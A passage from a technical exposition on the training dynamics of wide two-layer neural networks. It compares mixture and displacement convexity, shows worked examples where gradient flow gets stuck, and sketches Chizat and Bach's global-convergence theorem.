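A network with all its neurons at θ = 2.104 has zero loss, and neurons that start at θ = −1 can get there in two ways. Mixing transfers a growing share s of them from −1 to 2.104 without passing through the values in between. The output is then 2 + s and the loss is ½(1 − s)², which decreases from the start. Carrying moves all the neurons together along the line, so they have to pass θ = 1, where the output is −2 and the loss is 12.5.

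Moving only a small share of the neurons lowers the loss barrier but does not remove it. When a share s has reached θ = 1 and the rest are still at −1, the loss is ½(1 + 4s)². For one neuron in a thousand this is 0.504, compared with 0.5 at the start. The loss stays above 0.5 until the moving neurons pass θ = 2, so a flow that can only decrease the loss never moves them. Yet there are distributions with lower loss arbitrarily close to the one with all neurons at −1. Placing a share s at 2.104 gives a distribution at a Wasserstein distance of only 3.104√s, and its loss is below 0.5 for every s above 0. In the short-step formula, the jump from −1 to 2.104 would reduce the loss by more than the distance penalty only for steps h above about 4.8.

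The velocity formula also gives the outcome for other starting points. The cubic grows faster than the general existence theorem allows, so we assume all neurons start in a bounded interval. The velocity at θ = −1 and θ = 1 is zero whatever the other neurons do, so no neuron crosses either point. The share p of neurons above 1 therefore stays constant during training.

If all neurons start below 1, then p = 0. There φ is at most 2, so the output f is also at most 2 and the factor 3 − f is at least 1. Neurons to the left of −1 move right, and those between −1 and 1 move left. All of them end at −1, where the loss is 0.5, the lowest that any distribution without neurons above 1 can have.

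If any share p > 0 starts above 1, the loss goes to 0. The gap between output and target obeys

d(3 − f)/dt = −(3 − f) ∫ φ′(θ)² dμ

As long as f is below 3, the neurons above 1 move right, where φ is steeper. The integral therefore stays above a positive constant, and the gap closes exponentially fast. If f starts above 3, the neurons move the other way and f falls to 3. It cannot stop before reaching 3, because training stops at an output other than 3 only when all the neurons are at −1 or 1, and the output is then at most 2.

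Where the neurons end up depends on what share of them start on the right side. If a share p starts at one point above 1 and the rest stay at −1, the moving neurons must make up the whole shortfall, and they stop where φ(θ) = 2 + 1/p.

| Starting positions | Final positions | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.9 | All at −1 | 0.5 |
| All at 1.1 | All at 2.104 | 0 |
| 90% at −1, 10% at 1.1 | 90% at −1, 10% at 2.72 | 0 |
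| 99% at −1, 1% at 1.1 | 99% at −1, 1% at 4.89 | 0 |

The starts at 0.9 and 1.1 have almost the same initial loss, about 12.35, but end at different losses. The starts with 100%, 10% and 1% of the neurons above 1 all reach zero loss, but at different distributions, so the starting point also affects which of the many minimisers gradient descent reaches.

These results hold for the continuous flow. Gradient descent with large steps can jump over the hill. If all neurons start at −3, the flow takes them to −1, but one step with step size 0.01 moves them to 2.04, and further steps bring the loss to 0. Whether this happens depends on the step size and the starting point, not on convexity.

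### When a single point is a stable trap

Mei and colleagues give a general criterion for the stability of a distribution μ with all its mass at one point θ*. The distribution is stationary if the gradient of the first variation F′(μ) is zero at θ*. If the Hessian of F′(μ) at θ* (its matrix of second derivatives) also has only positive eigenvalues, there is a radius r₀ such that neurons that all start within r₀ of θ* converge to it exponentially fast.

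The reason appears when the neurons sit at θ* + δ_i, with small displacements δ_i whose average is δ̄. To leading order,

dδ_i/dt = −H δ_i − G δ̄

where H is the Hessian and G = 𝔼[∇φ(θ*; x)∇φ(θ*; x)ᵀ] comes from the change in the network's output. G has no negative eigenvalues, so it can only add to the pull. If H is positive, the displacements shrink.

The criterion depends only on the shape of F′(μ) near θ*, so a point mass at θ* is a bad trap when θ* is a local but not a global minimum of the point mass's own first variation. In the cubic example, the second derivative of F′(μ) at −1 is (2 − 3)·φ″(−1) = 6, so the trap is stable. The theorem guarantees only that the trap attracts within some radius, but solving the example directly shows that it attracts everything below θ = 1.

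Other kinds of stationary points matter less. Mei and colleagues also consider a stationary distribution with a point mass at θ*, where the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues and at least one negative one. If any remaining mass sits where F′(μ) is lower, and certain level sets are bounded, the flow cannot converge to this distribution from a start with a bounded density. In the cubic example, the second derivative is −30 when all neurons are at θ = 1. Neurons exactly at that point stay there, with a loss of 12.5, but the slightest shift sends them to one side or the other. Training can also get stuck in problems with inputs. Mei and colleagues simulated an idealised classification task in which the starting weights determine whether the final risk is low or high.

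### Displacement convexity

A different kind of convexity would give the guarantee that mixture convexity does not. Take the optimal transport plan between μ₀ and μ₁, and let every bit of mass travel in a straight line at constant speed from its old position θ₀ to its new position θ₁. At time s the mass is at (1−s)θ₀ + sθ₁, and its distribution is μ_s. The lifted risk is displacement convex if, for every pair μ₀ and μ₁,

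F(μ_s) ≤ (1−s)F(μ₀) + sF(μ₁)

It is λ-strongly displacement convex if the right-hand side can also be reduced by (λ/2)s(1−s)W₂(μ₀, μ₁)².

Displacement convexity is weaker than convexity in the weights. Convexity in the weights requires the convexity inequality to hold for every pairing of two networks' neurons, while displacement convexity requires it only for the optimal pairing (Daneshmand, Lee and Jin, 2023, *Efficient displacement convex optimization with particle gradient descent*). The objection that neurons can swap places therefore does not apply to displacement convexity, because the optimal transport plan between two orderings of the same neurons moves nothing.

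To see why it would give convergence, let T(θ) be the destination of the mass at θ on the way from μ to ν. Strong displacement convexity implies

F(ν) ≥ F(μ) + ∫ ∇F′(μ)(θ)·(T(θ) − θ) dμ(θ) + (λ/2)W₂(μ, ν)²

This bound contains the slopes of F′(μ) at the neurons, which drive the flow. If they are all zero, then F(ν) ≥ F(μ) for every ν, so a stationary point is a global minimum, even with λ = 0. If λ is positive, the excess loss is at most 1/(2λ) times the mean squared slope. The loss falls at a rate equal to the mean squared slope, so the excess shrinks at least as fast as e^{−2λt}.

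Neural network losses usually lack this property. Let neurons travel with constant velocities v(θ). For the squared loss, the second derivative along the path is

d²F/ds² = 𝔼[(df/ds)²] + 𝔼[(f − y) ∫ vᵀ∇²φ(θ; x)v dμ(θ)]

Along a mixture of two neuron distributions, the second derivative of the loss is a squared term, so it cannot be negative. Transport moves the neurons instead, which adds a term that can have either sign, the network's error multiplied by the curvature of the neurons' outputs in their parameters. In the example with inputs +1 and −1, a network with all neurons at (a, w) = (2, ½) fits one input and has loss ¼. A network with all neurons at (2, −½) fits the other input and has the same loss. Moving the neurons in a straight line between these two positions takes them through (2, 0), where the loss is ½.

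Strong weight decay can make the objective displacement convex. The penalty (λ/2)∫|θ|² dμ adds λ∫|v|² dμ to the second derivative, which compensates for the negative curvature if λ is large enough. Bayraktar, Han and Zhang (2026) prove this in *Continuous-time Online Learning via Mean-Field Neural Networks* for a squared loss without the factor ½, when λ is at least twice the product of a bound on the network's error and a bound on the curvature of a neuron. If outputs, labels and curvature are all at most 1 in absolute value, this means λ ≥ 4, far larger than the 0.01 and 0.001 in the earlier classification example. No λ is large enough for the cubic example, because its curvature 6θ is unbounded. Bayraktar and colleagues call displacement convexity too strong an assumption and develop methods that do not need it.

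*Muon Dynamics as a Spectral Wasserstein Flow* (2026) uses displacement convexity as a benchmark but calls it arguably too strong for many machine-learning objectives. For instance, a term ∫V dμ is displacement convex only if V is convex, which is rare for V(θ) = −𝔼[yφ(θ; x)]. Outside neural networks too, losses that measure the distance to a fixed target distribution are rarely displacement convex, and even the squared Wasserstein distance is not, according to *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025). Peyré writes that global convergence for quadratic interaction energies, which include the squared loss, is in general "out of reach".

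People still often infer convergence from the wrong kind of convexity. Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026) call this "a common source of confusion" in *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*, a review for physicists. They point out that the loss is convex in the density of neurons, but that mixing densities can require neurons to jump from one place to another, which they do not do under gradient descent. Mixture convexity therefore does not imply that training converges to a unique global minimum.

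### Concave targets and bump-like neurons

There are special problems in which displacement convexity does hold, at least in a limit. Javanmard, Mondelli and Montanari (2019), in *Analysis of a Two-Layer Neural Network via Displacement Convexity*, study a network whose neurons are bumps of width δ:

f_μ(x) = ∫ K_δ(x − w) dμ(w)

Each bump K_δ has total volume 1 and is zero outside a small region around its centre w. The centres are the only trainable parameters. Javanmard and colleagues deliberately leave out output weights, because fitting them is an ordinary least-squares problem and would make the task too easy. The inputs are uniformly distributed on a bounded convex region, and the target function f* is smooth and non-negative with total volume 1.

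For any positive width δ, the loss is not displacement convex. Its interaction term depends on how much two bumps overlap, as a function of the distance between their centres. That function would have to be convex, but it is itself a bump. As δ shrinks, however, the output f_μ(x) approaches the density ρ(x) of centres at x, and the loss approaches a constant multiple of

½∫ (f*(x) − ρ(x))² dx = ½∫ f*² dx − ∫ f*ρ dx + ½∫ ρ² dx

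The term −∫f*ρ is displacement convex when the target f* is concave. The term ½∫ρ² penalises crowding and is also displacement convex, by a theorem of Robert McCann. If the target is α-strongly concave, with downward curvature at least α in every direction, the whole expression is α-strongly displacement convex and has a single minimiser, the density ρ = f*.

The main theorem extends this to stochastic gradient descent with finitely many neurons. After training time t, the loss is at most its starting value times e^{−2αt}, plus error terms. These errors vanish as the number of neurons goes to infinity and the step size to zero, and then δ and the small added noise go to zero. The rate does not depend on the input dimension. Javanmard and colleagues stress that the finite network's loss is still non-convex and probably has many local minima, which gradient descent avoids.

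The proof gives little information about networks of realistic size, because its error bound grows exponentially in t/δ^{d+2}, where d is the input dimension. In experiments with 200 neurons, a concave target on the interval [−1, 1] and bump widths δ of 1/5, 1/10 and 1/20, the measured loss still followed the predicted curve closely and levelled off at an approximation error that was smaller for smaller δ. With 20 neurons, narrower bumps made the fit worse because they left much of the interval uncovered. Training also converged for a target with two peaks, which is not concave, so concavity is sufficient for convergence in this model but apparently not necessary. Javanmard and colleagues have no proof for non-concave targets.

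Daneshmand and colleagues add a second exception, for networks with two-dimensional inputs spread uniformly over a circle and neurons that output only 0 or 1. Training such a network amounts to minimising the energy distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions on a line. The energy distance subtracts the average distance between pairs of neurons. This term does not break convexity along the transport path, because optimal transport on a line keeps the neurons in order, so the distance between any two of them changes linearly. For displacement convex losses in general, they prove that gradient descent on finitely many neurons converges at rates like those for ordinary convex functions, with W₂ in place of the usual distance between weight settings.

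## Wide networks that reach the optimum and wide networks that get stuck

For most networks the lifted risk is not displacement convex, so no general argument shows where training ends. The infinite-width equation can still predict success or failure in particular problems. In one classification problem, a small dip in the activation function traps all 800 neurons. In a regression problem with three data points, ReLU networks of every width fail to fit the data perfectly, although two neurons are enough to do so.

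### Telling two Gaussians apart

Mei and colleagues studied two classes of inputs with the same mean but different spreads. With probability ½ the label is 1 and the d coordinates of the input are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 + Δ. Otherwise the label is −1 and the standard deviation is 1 − Δ. The length of the input is enough to tell the classes apart when d is large, but no single direction in the input space separates them.

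Each neuron contributes σ(w·x), without an offset or an output weight. The activation σ equals −2.5 for inputs up to 0.5, rises linearly to 7.5 at 1.5, and stays there for larger inputs.

The data distribution is rotationally symmetric. If the initial weight distribution is too, it stays symmetric throughout training, and only the distribution of the weight lengths r = |w| can change. The flow then reduces to an equation in one variable. No finite network has this symmetry exactly, so the simplification holds only at infinite width.

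When d is large, the network's output depends almost entirely on the class. A neuron of length r receives an input w·x that is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation (1 ± Δ)r. Averaged over all directions, such neurons contribute q((1 ± Δ)r), where q(s) = 𝔼[σ(sG)] and G is a standard Gaussian variable. The outputs on the two classes and the loss are

f₊ = ∫ q((1+Δ)r) dμ(r),  f₋ = ∫ q((1−Δ)r) dμ(r)

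F(μ) = ¼(f₊ − 1)² + ¼(f₋ + 1)²

When Δ is below about 0.47, no distribution reaches zero loss, and the unique best distribution of lengths puts all neurons at one length. Above that threshold, many distributions reach zero loss.

The convergence theorem requires the starting lengths to have a bounded density and the starting loss for large d to be below ½, the loss of a network that always outputs 0. Then, for any tolerance η and failure probability δ, stochastic gradient descent comes within η of the lowest loss with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that d is at least d₀, the network has at least C₀d neurons, and the step size is at most 1/(C₀d) but not extremely small. At the largest allowed step size, this takes C₀Td steps, where the constants d₀, C₀ and T depend on η and δ. Each step uses a new example, so the number of examples grows linearly with d and does not depend on the width.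 The proof does not estimate how T grows as η shrinks.

The argument excludes every other place where the flow could end. For large d, the first variation at length r is

F′(μ)(r) = ½(f₊ − 1) q((1+Δ)r) + ½(f₋ + 1) q((1−Δ)r)

Because q increases with its argument for this activation, F′(μ) slopes the same way at every length if f₊ and f₋ are both too low or both too high. Neurons can then come to rest only at length 0 or at infinity. A network at either extreme gives both classes the same output, so its loss is at least ½, and a flow whose loss starts below ½ cannot end there. If one output is too low and the other too high, F′(μ) has at most one flat point between 0 and infinity. If that point is a minimum, the neurons gather there and form the best distribution. If it is a maximum, the instability result for point masses rules it out as an endpoint for any start with a bounded density. In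 the only remaining case, both outputs are correct and the loss is 0.

Mei and colleagues simulated networks with 800 neurons and found that stochastic gradient descent reached a final loss close to the predicted minimum over a range of values of Δ, although they made only one run per value. With d = 40 and Δ = 0.8, histograms of the weight lengths also matched the numerical solution of the one-variable equation.

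The theorem extends to a harder version, in which the two classes differ only in a fixed fraction of the directions and the network has to learn which ones. Mei and colleagues also trained ReLU networks with output weights and offsets on this version, although the theorem does not cover such networks. With d = 320, 60 informative directions and 800 neurons, the loss became very small, but only after long stretches in which it barely moved.

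### The same data with a dip in the activation

Mei and colleagues then used their theory to design an example in which training fails. By their stability criterion, the distribution with all weights at zero is a trap if its first variation has a strict local minimum at zero. In this problem, that requires an activation that bends downwards at 0. They kept the activation at −2.5 for negative inputs, but made it fall to −4 at 0.5 and then rise to 7.5 at 1.5.

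A network of 800 neurons, with d = 320 and Δ = 0.5, was trained twice from random Gaussian weights, with a typical length of 0.4 in one run and 0.1 in the other. The loss became small in the run that started at 0.4. In the run that started at 0.1, the weights shrank almost to zero, the loss stayed high, and the network misclassified half of the inputs, which is no better than guessing. The one-variable equation tracks both runs.

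The formulas for large d explain the difference. If all neurons have the same length, they give these values:

| Length of all weights | Output on the wide class (label 1) | Output on the narrow class (label −1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.50 | −2.50 | 3.63 |
| 0.1 | −2.68 | −2.56 | 3.99 |
| 0.2 | −2.77 | −2.62 | 4.21 |
| 0.4 | −2.25 | −2.73 | 3.39 |
| 1 | −0.20 | −2.50 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1.05 | −1.17 | 0.01 |

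As long as the neurons keep a common length, gradient flow decreases the value in the last column. That value peaks near 0.2, so a start at 0.1 returns to 0 and a start at 0.4 descends on the other side of the peak. Both starts have a loss far above ½, so the convergence theorem would not apply to either, even with a monotone activation. The theorem's condition on the starting loss is sufficient but, as the successful run shows, not necessary.

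Mixture convexity holds for both activations. With the non-monotone one, if all neurons are at length 0 and one in ten jumps directly to length 2, the loss drops from 3.63 to 2.94, and it keeps falling as more neurons jump. But gradient descent has to move the neurons through the lengths in between, where the dip makes the loss rise. With the monotone activation, the same neurons would move outwards from the start because q increases at every length. Training succeeds in that case because of the shape of F′(μ) along the neurons' path, not because of mixture convexity.

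### How small ReLU weights line up

An activation with a dip is unusual, but ordinary ReLU networks can also get stuck if their weights start small. The cause is early alignment, which Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly described in 2018 with heuristic arguments. Boursier and Flammarion (2024) analyzed it rigorously in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*. The output of their network is the sum of its neurons, and each neuron's weights start at a size proportional to λ/√m. For ReLU, this is equivalent to the mean-field scaling with weights that start at a size proportional to λ.

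While all weights are small, the network's output is close to 0, and the error on each example is simply minus its label. The neurons then hardly influence one another. For the squared loss on n examples, a neuron with input weights w and output weight a follows

dw/dt = a D(w),  da/dt = w·D(w),  D(w) = (1/n) Σ y_k x_k

where the sum runs over the examples with w·x_k > 0. The vector D(w) is the label-weighted average of the inputs to which the neuron responds, and it stays constant until the neuron starts or stops responding to some example.

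A neuron that starts at a small enough size λ settles on a direction while the output is still almost 0. Its size grows at most exponentially, so it needs a time of order ln(1/λ) to affect the output noticeably. Its direction turns at a speed that does not depend on λ. For a neuron with a = |w|, the cosine c of the angle between w and D(w) obeys dc/dt = |D(w)|(1 − c²), which brings c close to 1 in a time that depends only on the data and the starting angle.

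Neurons with positive output weights climb the function G(w) = w·D(w) on the unit sphere, and neurons with negative output weights descend it. They end near its local maxima and minima, which Boursier and Flammarion call extremal vectors. There is at most one extremal vector for each set of examples that a neuron can respond to, and usually there are far fewer. Most earlier studies of training from start to finish involved only one or two extremal vectors. Neurons that respond to no example do not move and output zero on the training data.

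The theorem covers all neurons except those that start almost opposite to D(w), which may turn arbitrarily slowly. It also assumes that G has no saddle points, though a second version relaxes this assumption. For two ReLU neurons, *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) gives a bound on the alignment time that is proportional to the initial size of the weights and independent of the input dimension. This result also excludes neurons that start nearly opposite to the direction of alignment.

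### Three points that no width can fit

Boursier and Flammarion construct a data set on which this alignment makes training fail. It has three inputs on a line, with a second coordinate near 1 that acts as an offset. The outer inputs are near −1 and 1 with labels near 1, and the middle input is near 0 with a small positive label. The result holds for all such data within a tolerance, so it does not depend on exact values.

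They prove that for every width m and every λ below a threshold λ̃ determined by the data, the network converges to the least-squares line for the three points. The final loss is positive, although two neurons can fit the data exactly.

The network gets there in three phases:

1. All labels are positive, and any two inputs (with their second coordinates) have a positive inner product. For neurons with positive output weights there is only one extremal vector, the average of all y_k x_k. Every such neuron that responds to at least one example turns towards it and ends up responding to all three.
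2. These neurons grow together. Since each of them is active on all the data, their combined output is linear there, and training drives it to the least-squares line. The neurons with negative output weights stay close to 0.
3. At the least-squares line the network fits the outer labels too low and the middle label too high. A new neuron with a positive output weight that responded only to one outer point would reduce the loss, but none is left in such a position. A new neuron with a negative output weight would increase the loss or leave it unchanged, so the small negative neurons do not grow usefully either.

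In Boursier and Flammarion's main experiment, the inputs are −0.75, −0.5 and 0.125, with labels 1.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The function 4·ReLU(−x − 0.475) + 1.28·ReLU(x + 0.5) passes through all three points. They trained 200,000 neurons from λ = 0.001 for 2 million steps of size 0.001. By then the weights had stopped moving, and the network had converged to the least-squares line, about 0.64 − 0.06x, with a loss of 0.088. Every neuron responded to either all three inputs or none.

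This end point fails the test for a global minimum. The least-squares errors are orthogonal to any function that is linear on the data, so F′(μ) is 0 at every neuron in the network. But F′(μ) is about −0.02 at (a, w, b) = (1, −1, −0.6), which is a neuron that responds only to the leftmost input. Placing a little mass there would lower the loss, but the network has no neurons nearby for gradient descent to move there.

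The threshold λ̃ does not depend on the width because the argument follows each neuron separately. During alignment, the network's output is an average over neurons of size about λ, so it is small however many neurons there are, and the time a neuron needs to turn depends on the data. Boursier and Flammarion note that two concurrent analyses of early alignment gave no explicit bound on the initial scale, so those results do not carry over to infinite width.

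### Which hypotheses the example breaks

The example falls outside the theorems that guarantee a global minimum for infinitely wide networks whose starting weights cover all directions. Chizat and Bach's version requires a differentiable activation, which excludes ReLU. Wojtowytsch extended the result to ReLU, but only for input data spread out smoothly enough that a small change in a neuron's weights turns it on or off only for a set of inputs with small probability. A Gaussian distribution satisfies this condition, but any finite training set violates it, because a small weight change can make a neuron stop responding to a whole example.

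The smoothness condition keeps neurons present in every direction. If the velocity changes gradually with direction, the flow can stretch and squeeze the distribution of directions but cannot open a hole in it in finite time. With ReLU and three data points, the velocity jumps at the boundary between neurons that respond to none of the examples and neurons that respond to one. The former do not move, while the latter move away from the boundary at a nonzero speed, leaving an empty gap. Such gaps open in directions where neurons would be needed later.

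Boursier and Flammarion assume that every neuron starts with |a| ≥ |w|, and Wojtowytsch assumes |a| ≤ |w|. Both assumptions hold only when |a| = |w|, as in the three-point experiment, so Boursier and Flammarion conclude that their start is compatible with the convergence theorem. Strictly, it does not meet the theorem's conditions, because Wojtowytsch requires some mass in every open cone of the region |a| < |w|, and a start with |a| = |w| puts all its mass on the boundary of that region. This is probably a technicality, since up to scale a ReLU neuron's contribution depends only on the direction of w and the sign of a, and the start covers all combinations of these.

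If a neuron starts with |a| ≥ |w|, its output weight can never change sign, because a² − |w|² stays constant during training. If some neurons start with |a| < |w|, their output weights can cross 0, and Boursier and Flammarion report that on the three-point data this keeps all directions occupied and leads to a global minimum. The proven failure therefore depends on the restriction on the starting weights, the kink in the activation and the finite data.

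Training can also get stuck without this restriction. A second experiment used 40 random inputs between −1 and 1, labels from a network of eight neurons, and initial weights a and w drawn independently from Gaussian distributions. The trained network first behaved like a single neuron, then like four, and finally settled at the equivalent of five. It missed two small bumps in the target because no neurons remained in the directions needed to produce them. Such a failure has not yet been proved for independent starting weights.

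The activation also matters. Leaky ReLU has a small positive slope for negative inputs, where ReLU's slope is 0. On the three-point data, some leaky neurons therefore move so slowly that all directions stay occupied, and a sufficiently wide network still fits the data. Training can still fail on this data only if λ̃ is allowed to shrink as the width grows. Boursier and Flammarion expect training with leaky ReLU to fail on more complicated data too, and they suspect the same for classification, but they have proved neither.

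### Choosing the starting weights

Neither |a| < |w| nor |a| ≥ |w| at initialization guarantees that training reaches a global minimum for every data set. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025) gives an example with two data points and two neurons where training can fail if |a| < |w|. The output weights start close to 0 and can change sign during training, which can keep the network from reaching a global minimum even though both neurons initially respond to both points. Starting with |a| ≥ |w| prevents the sign change, but the same condition traps the three-point network.

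Training can succeed from a very small initial scale and fail from a larger one. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) reports experiments on linear targets in 100 dimensions, with standard random weights and with the same weights multiplied by 10⁻⁸. Two ReLU neurons are enough to represent a linear function, but networks with exactly two hidden neurons did not consistently reach the global optimum. In an example with four hidden neurons, no single neuron pointed along the target direction, but the sums of the neurons with positive and with negative output weights recovered it exactly. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) analyses alignment under stochastic gradient descent, where the starting weights also influence which representation the network learns.

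Larger starting weights avoid early alignment, but if they are large enough, the network enters the neural tangent kernel regime and learns no new features. Boursier and Flammarion suggest that an intermediate scale may be the best compromise in practice, and add that such scales are harder to analyse than either extreme.

A poor fit to the training data may also be less harmful than it looks. In both experiments, the final network appeared to be the best possible fit for its effective number of neurons. *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024), a follow-up, studies data from a linear model with Gaussian inputs. With many training examples, only two extremal vectors remain, and training stops at a simple network that can predict new data well even though it does not fit the training set exactly.

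There is much less theory for deeper networks. Experiments have found early alignment in more complex architectures and on real data, but according to the survey *Compressive Sensing* (2026), extending the analysis of ReLU networks beyond two layers is still largely an open problem.

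## When gradient flow can stop only at a global minimum

Gradient flow can stop wherever the first variation F′(μ) has zero gradient at every neuron, but at a global minimum F′(μ) must also take its lowest value at every neuron. Chizat and Bach found conditions under which gradient flow, if it converges, always reaches a global minimum. The main conditions concern the neuron function and the starting weights. The theorem has two forms, one for neurons that scale like ReLU neurons and one for neurons with a bounded activation and a trainable output weight.

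### Two forms of the theorem

Both forms rely on homogeneity. A function is p-homogeneous if multiplying its argument by any c > 0 multiplies its value by cᵖ.

The 2-homogeneous form covers neurons with φ(cθ; x) = c²φ(θ; x). ReLU neurons scale like this, and so do neurons that compute the square (θ·x)², for which training amounts to a low-rank matrix decomposition. The theorem assumes the following:

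- **Loss.** R is convex and differentiable in the output, and its derivative is Lipschitz on bounded sets and bounded wherever the loss is. The squared and logistic losses qualify.
- **Neuron function.** φ is 2-homogeneous and differentiable in θ, with a locally Lipschitz derivative, and θ has at least two components. Any penalty must be 2-homogeneous too, as weight decay is.
- **Start.** The support of μ₀ lies inside a ball and separates a small sphere around the origin from a larger one, so that every continuous path from one sphere to the other meets the support. The uniform distribution on a sphere between the two is the simplest example.
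- **Sard-type regularity.** Call a level v regular if the slope of F′(μ) along the unit sphere is nonzero everywhere on the set where F′(μ) = v. Regular levels must be dense in the range of F′(μ) on the sphere.
- **Convergence.** The flow μ_t converges to some distribution μ∞ in the Wasserstein distance W₂.

The conclusion is that μ∞ is a global minimiser of the lifted risk.

The output-weight form covers contributions a·ψ(w; x), where a is the output weight and w stands for all the neuron's other parameters. Scaling a alone by c scales the contribution by c. The function ψ must be bounded and differentiable with a Lipschitz derivative, which is true of sigmoid neurons on reasonable data. Any penalty must be |a| times a function of w with the same properties. The conditions on the loss and on convergence stay as they are, and the Sard-type condition now applies to the function

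g(w) = F′(μ)(1, w)

so that F′(μ)(a, w) = a·g(w) when there is no penalty. The starting support must lie between a = −r₀ and a = r₀ for some r₀, and every path from one of these values to the other must meet it. Setting all output weights to zero and spreading w over its whole range satisfies this.

The output-weight form also needs a condition at the edge of the range of w. If w ranges over the whole space, g must converge in every direction as w goes to infinity, and the limiting function must also have the Sard-type property. If w is confined to a bounded convex region, the slope of g perpendicular to the boundary must be zero there.

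Chizat and Bach consider homogeneity and the spread-out start the key conditions. They call the Sard-type condition technical, because the known functions that violate it are artificial constructions. It holds automatically if the number of continuous derivatives of F′(μ) on the sphere is at least the number of parameters per neuron minus one. The condition at the edge is also technical. Convexity of the loss is essential, because without it the test for a global minimum fails.

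Differentiability of φ looks technical too, but the ReLU networks that get stuck on three data points show that it can matter.

No finite network satisfies the condition on the initialization, because finitely many points cannot separate two spheres in two or more dimensions. The result still carries over to finite networks in the limit of large width. For any tolerance ε, the infinite-width flow reaches a loss within ε/2 of the minimum at some time t₀. A sufficiently wide network that starts close to μ₀ follows this flow closely up to t₀, so its loss at t₀ is within ε of the minimum, and gradient flow never raises the loss afterwards. The argument does not show how wide the network must be for a given ε.

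### How the proof works

Bach and Chizat give a shorter proof of the 2-homogeneous form for neuron functions with many continuous derivatives. It again splits each neuron into a length r and a direction η on the unit sphere, and it records the squared length in each direction in a measure ν, which determines the output:

ν = (1/m) Σ_i r_i² δ_{η_i},  f(x) = ∫ φ(η; x) dν(η)

Unlike μ, the measure ν can have any total mass. The first variation scales in the same way as the neurons, F′(μ)(rη) = r²F′(μ)(η), and gradient flow becomes

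dr_i/dt = −2r_i F′(μ)(η_i),  dη_i/dt = −∇F′(μ)(η_i)

where ∇ is the gradient along the sphere. The squared length of a neuron therefore grows at the relative rate −4F′(μ)(η_i). Unlike the mass of μ, the mass of ν in a region can thus change without any neuron crossing its boundary, because the neurons already there get longer or shorter.

In the earlier example with inputs +1 and −1 and label 1, a network with all weights at zero is stationary, and its first variation is −½a|w|. This equals −¼ at the unit vector with a = w = 1/√2, so the squared length of a tiny neuron in that direction grows like eᵗ. A network with any such neuron therefore leaves the stationary point.

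The proof then has four steps.

1. **Full support survives for all finite time.** The directions move along a smooth velocity field, so at every time t the map from starting directions to current directions is a smooth, invertible map of the sphere onto itself. The change in length multiplies the mass in each direction by a positive factor. If ν has mass in every direction at the start, it does at every later time, though perhaps not in the limit.

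2. **The limit has zero first variation on its support.** Wherever F′(μ∞) is nonzero, the lengths would still be growing or shrinking. Neurons can therefore no longer come to rest at different values of F′(μ), which is one of the two ways in which a stationary point can fail to be a global minimum.

3. **The first variation cannot be negative anywhere else.** Suppose that it is. Choose a regular level v < 0 above its lowest value on the sphere, and let K be the set of directions where F′(μ∞) ≤ v. At the boundary of K the slope is nonzero and points outwards, so neurons moving downhill can enter K but not leave it. Since ν_t converges, there is a time t₀ after which the boundary still has this property and F′(μ_t) is below v/2 throughout K. From then on the mass in K satisfies

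   dν_t(K)/dt ≥ 2|v| ν_t(K)

   By the first step ν_t(K) is positive at t₀, so it grows exponentially without limit. That contradicts the convergence of ν_t.

4. **Convexity gives the global minimum.** F′(μ∞) is now nonnegative everywhere and zero on the support, which is the test for a global minimum when the total mass is free. Leaving the mass free makes no difference here, because a measure of total mass M gives the same output as a probability distribution whose neurons are √M times as long.

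The proof uses mixture convexity only in the last step. It relies on homogeneity and the spread-out initialization to show that mass moves to where F′(μ) is lowest.

On the three-point data of the previous section, step 3 fails for lack of neurons. At the least-squares line, F′(μ) is about −0.02 at (a, w, b) = (1, −1, −0.6), or −0.009 after scaling that vector to unit length. If a neuron pointed in this direction, its squared length would at first grow by about 3.5% per unit of time, but no neuron is left there by the time the flow reaches the line.

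The original proof by Chizat and Bach is harder because it allows penalties with kinks, which make the velocity of the neurons discontinuous. It also shows that a finite network near a stationary point that fails the test eventually moves away from that point if at least one of its neurons lies in a certain region of parameter space. A wider network is more likely to have such a neuron.

In the output-weight form, a neuron's output weight a obeys da/dt = −g(w), so a grows linearly, not exponentially, where g is negative. The neuron's other parameters w move towards lower values of g when a is positive, but towards higher values when a is negative, so a neuron that starts with negative a may leave the region where g is negative before a turns positive.

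Chizat and Bach saw the effect when they used the method to recover five spikes from a blurred signal. When all output weights started at 0, training succeeded with more than seven neurons. When they all started at 1, it failed with 15 neurons and succeeded with 30. Starting half the weights at 1 and half at −1 also avoided the problem.

### Full support without homogeneity

Starting with full support is not enough on its own. In the cubic example, each neuron contributes φ(θ) = θ³ − 3θ and the output has to equal 3. Suppose θ is restricted to [−3, 3], neurons stop if they reach either end, and the starting distribution is smooth, with mass everywhere in the interval but only 5% of it above 1.

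As before, no neuron crosses −1 or 1. The value of φ is at most 2 below θ = 1, where 95% of the neurons are, and at most 18 above it, where the other 5% are, so the output cannot exceed 0.95·2 + 0.05·18 = 2.8. The factor 3 − f in the velocity stays at 0.2 or more, so the neurons keep moving. The 95% end at −1, where φ = 2, and the 5% end at the wall at 3, where φ = 18. The final output is 2.8 and the final loss is ½·0.2² = 0.02. The lowest possible loss is still 0, because 2.104 lies inside the interval.

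At the end, F′(μ) is −0.4 at θ = −1 and −3.6 at θ = 3, so the test for a global minimum fails. Neurons are present at θ = 3, where F′(μ) is lowest, but their share stays at 5% and each can contribute at most 18. The flow reaches zero loss only if the share of neurons above θ = 1 is at least 1/16, or 6.25%. Without the walls, any positive share was enough.

Because of the walls, the support also does not stay full. While the loss is falling, neurons near −3 move right and leave an empty stretch behind them. In the output-weight form, the condition of zero slope at the boundary prevents this.

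### What a trainable output weight changes

Suppose that each neuron also has an output weight a, so that it contributes aφ(θ). The neurons now follow

da/dt = (3 − f)φ(θ),  dθ/dt = 3(3 − f)a(θ² − 1)

with θ still confined to [−3, 3]. The slope of φ at the walls is 24, so the boundary condition fails and the output-weight form does not apply. The outcome is easy to calculate directly, though. The gap between target and output satisfies

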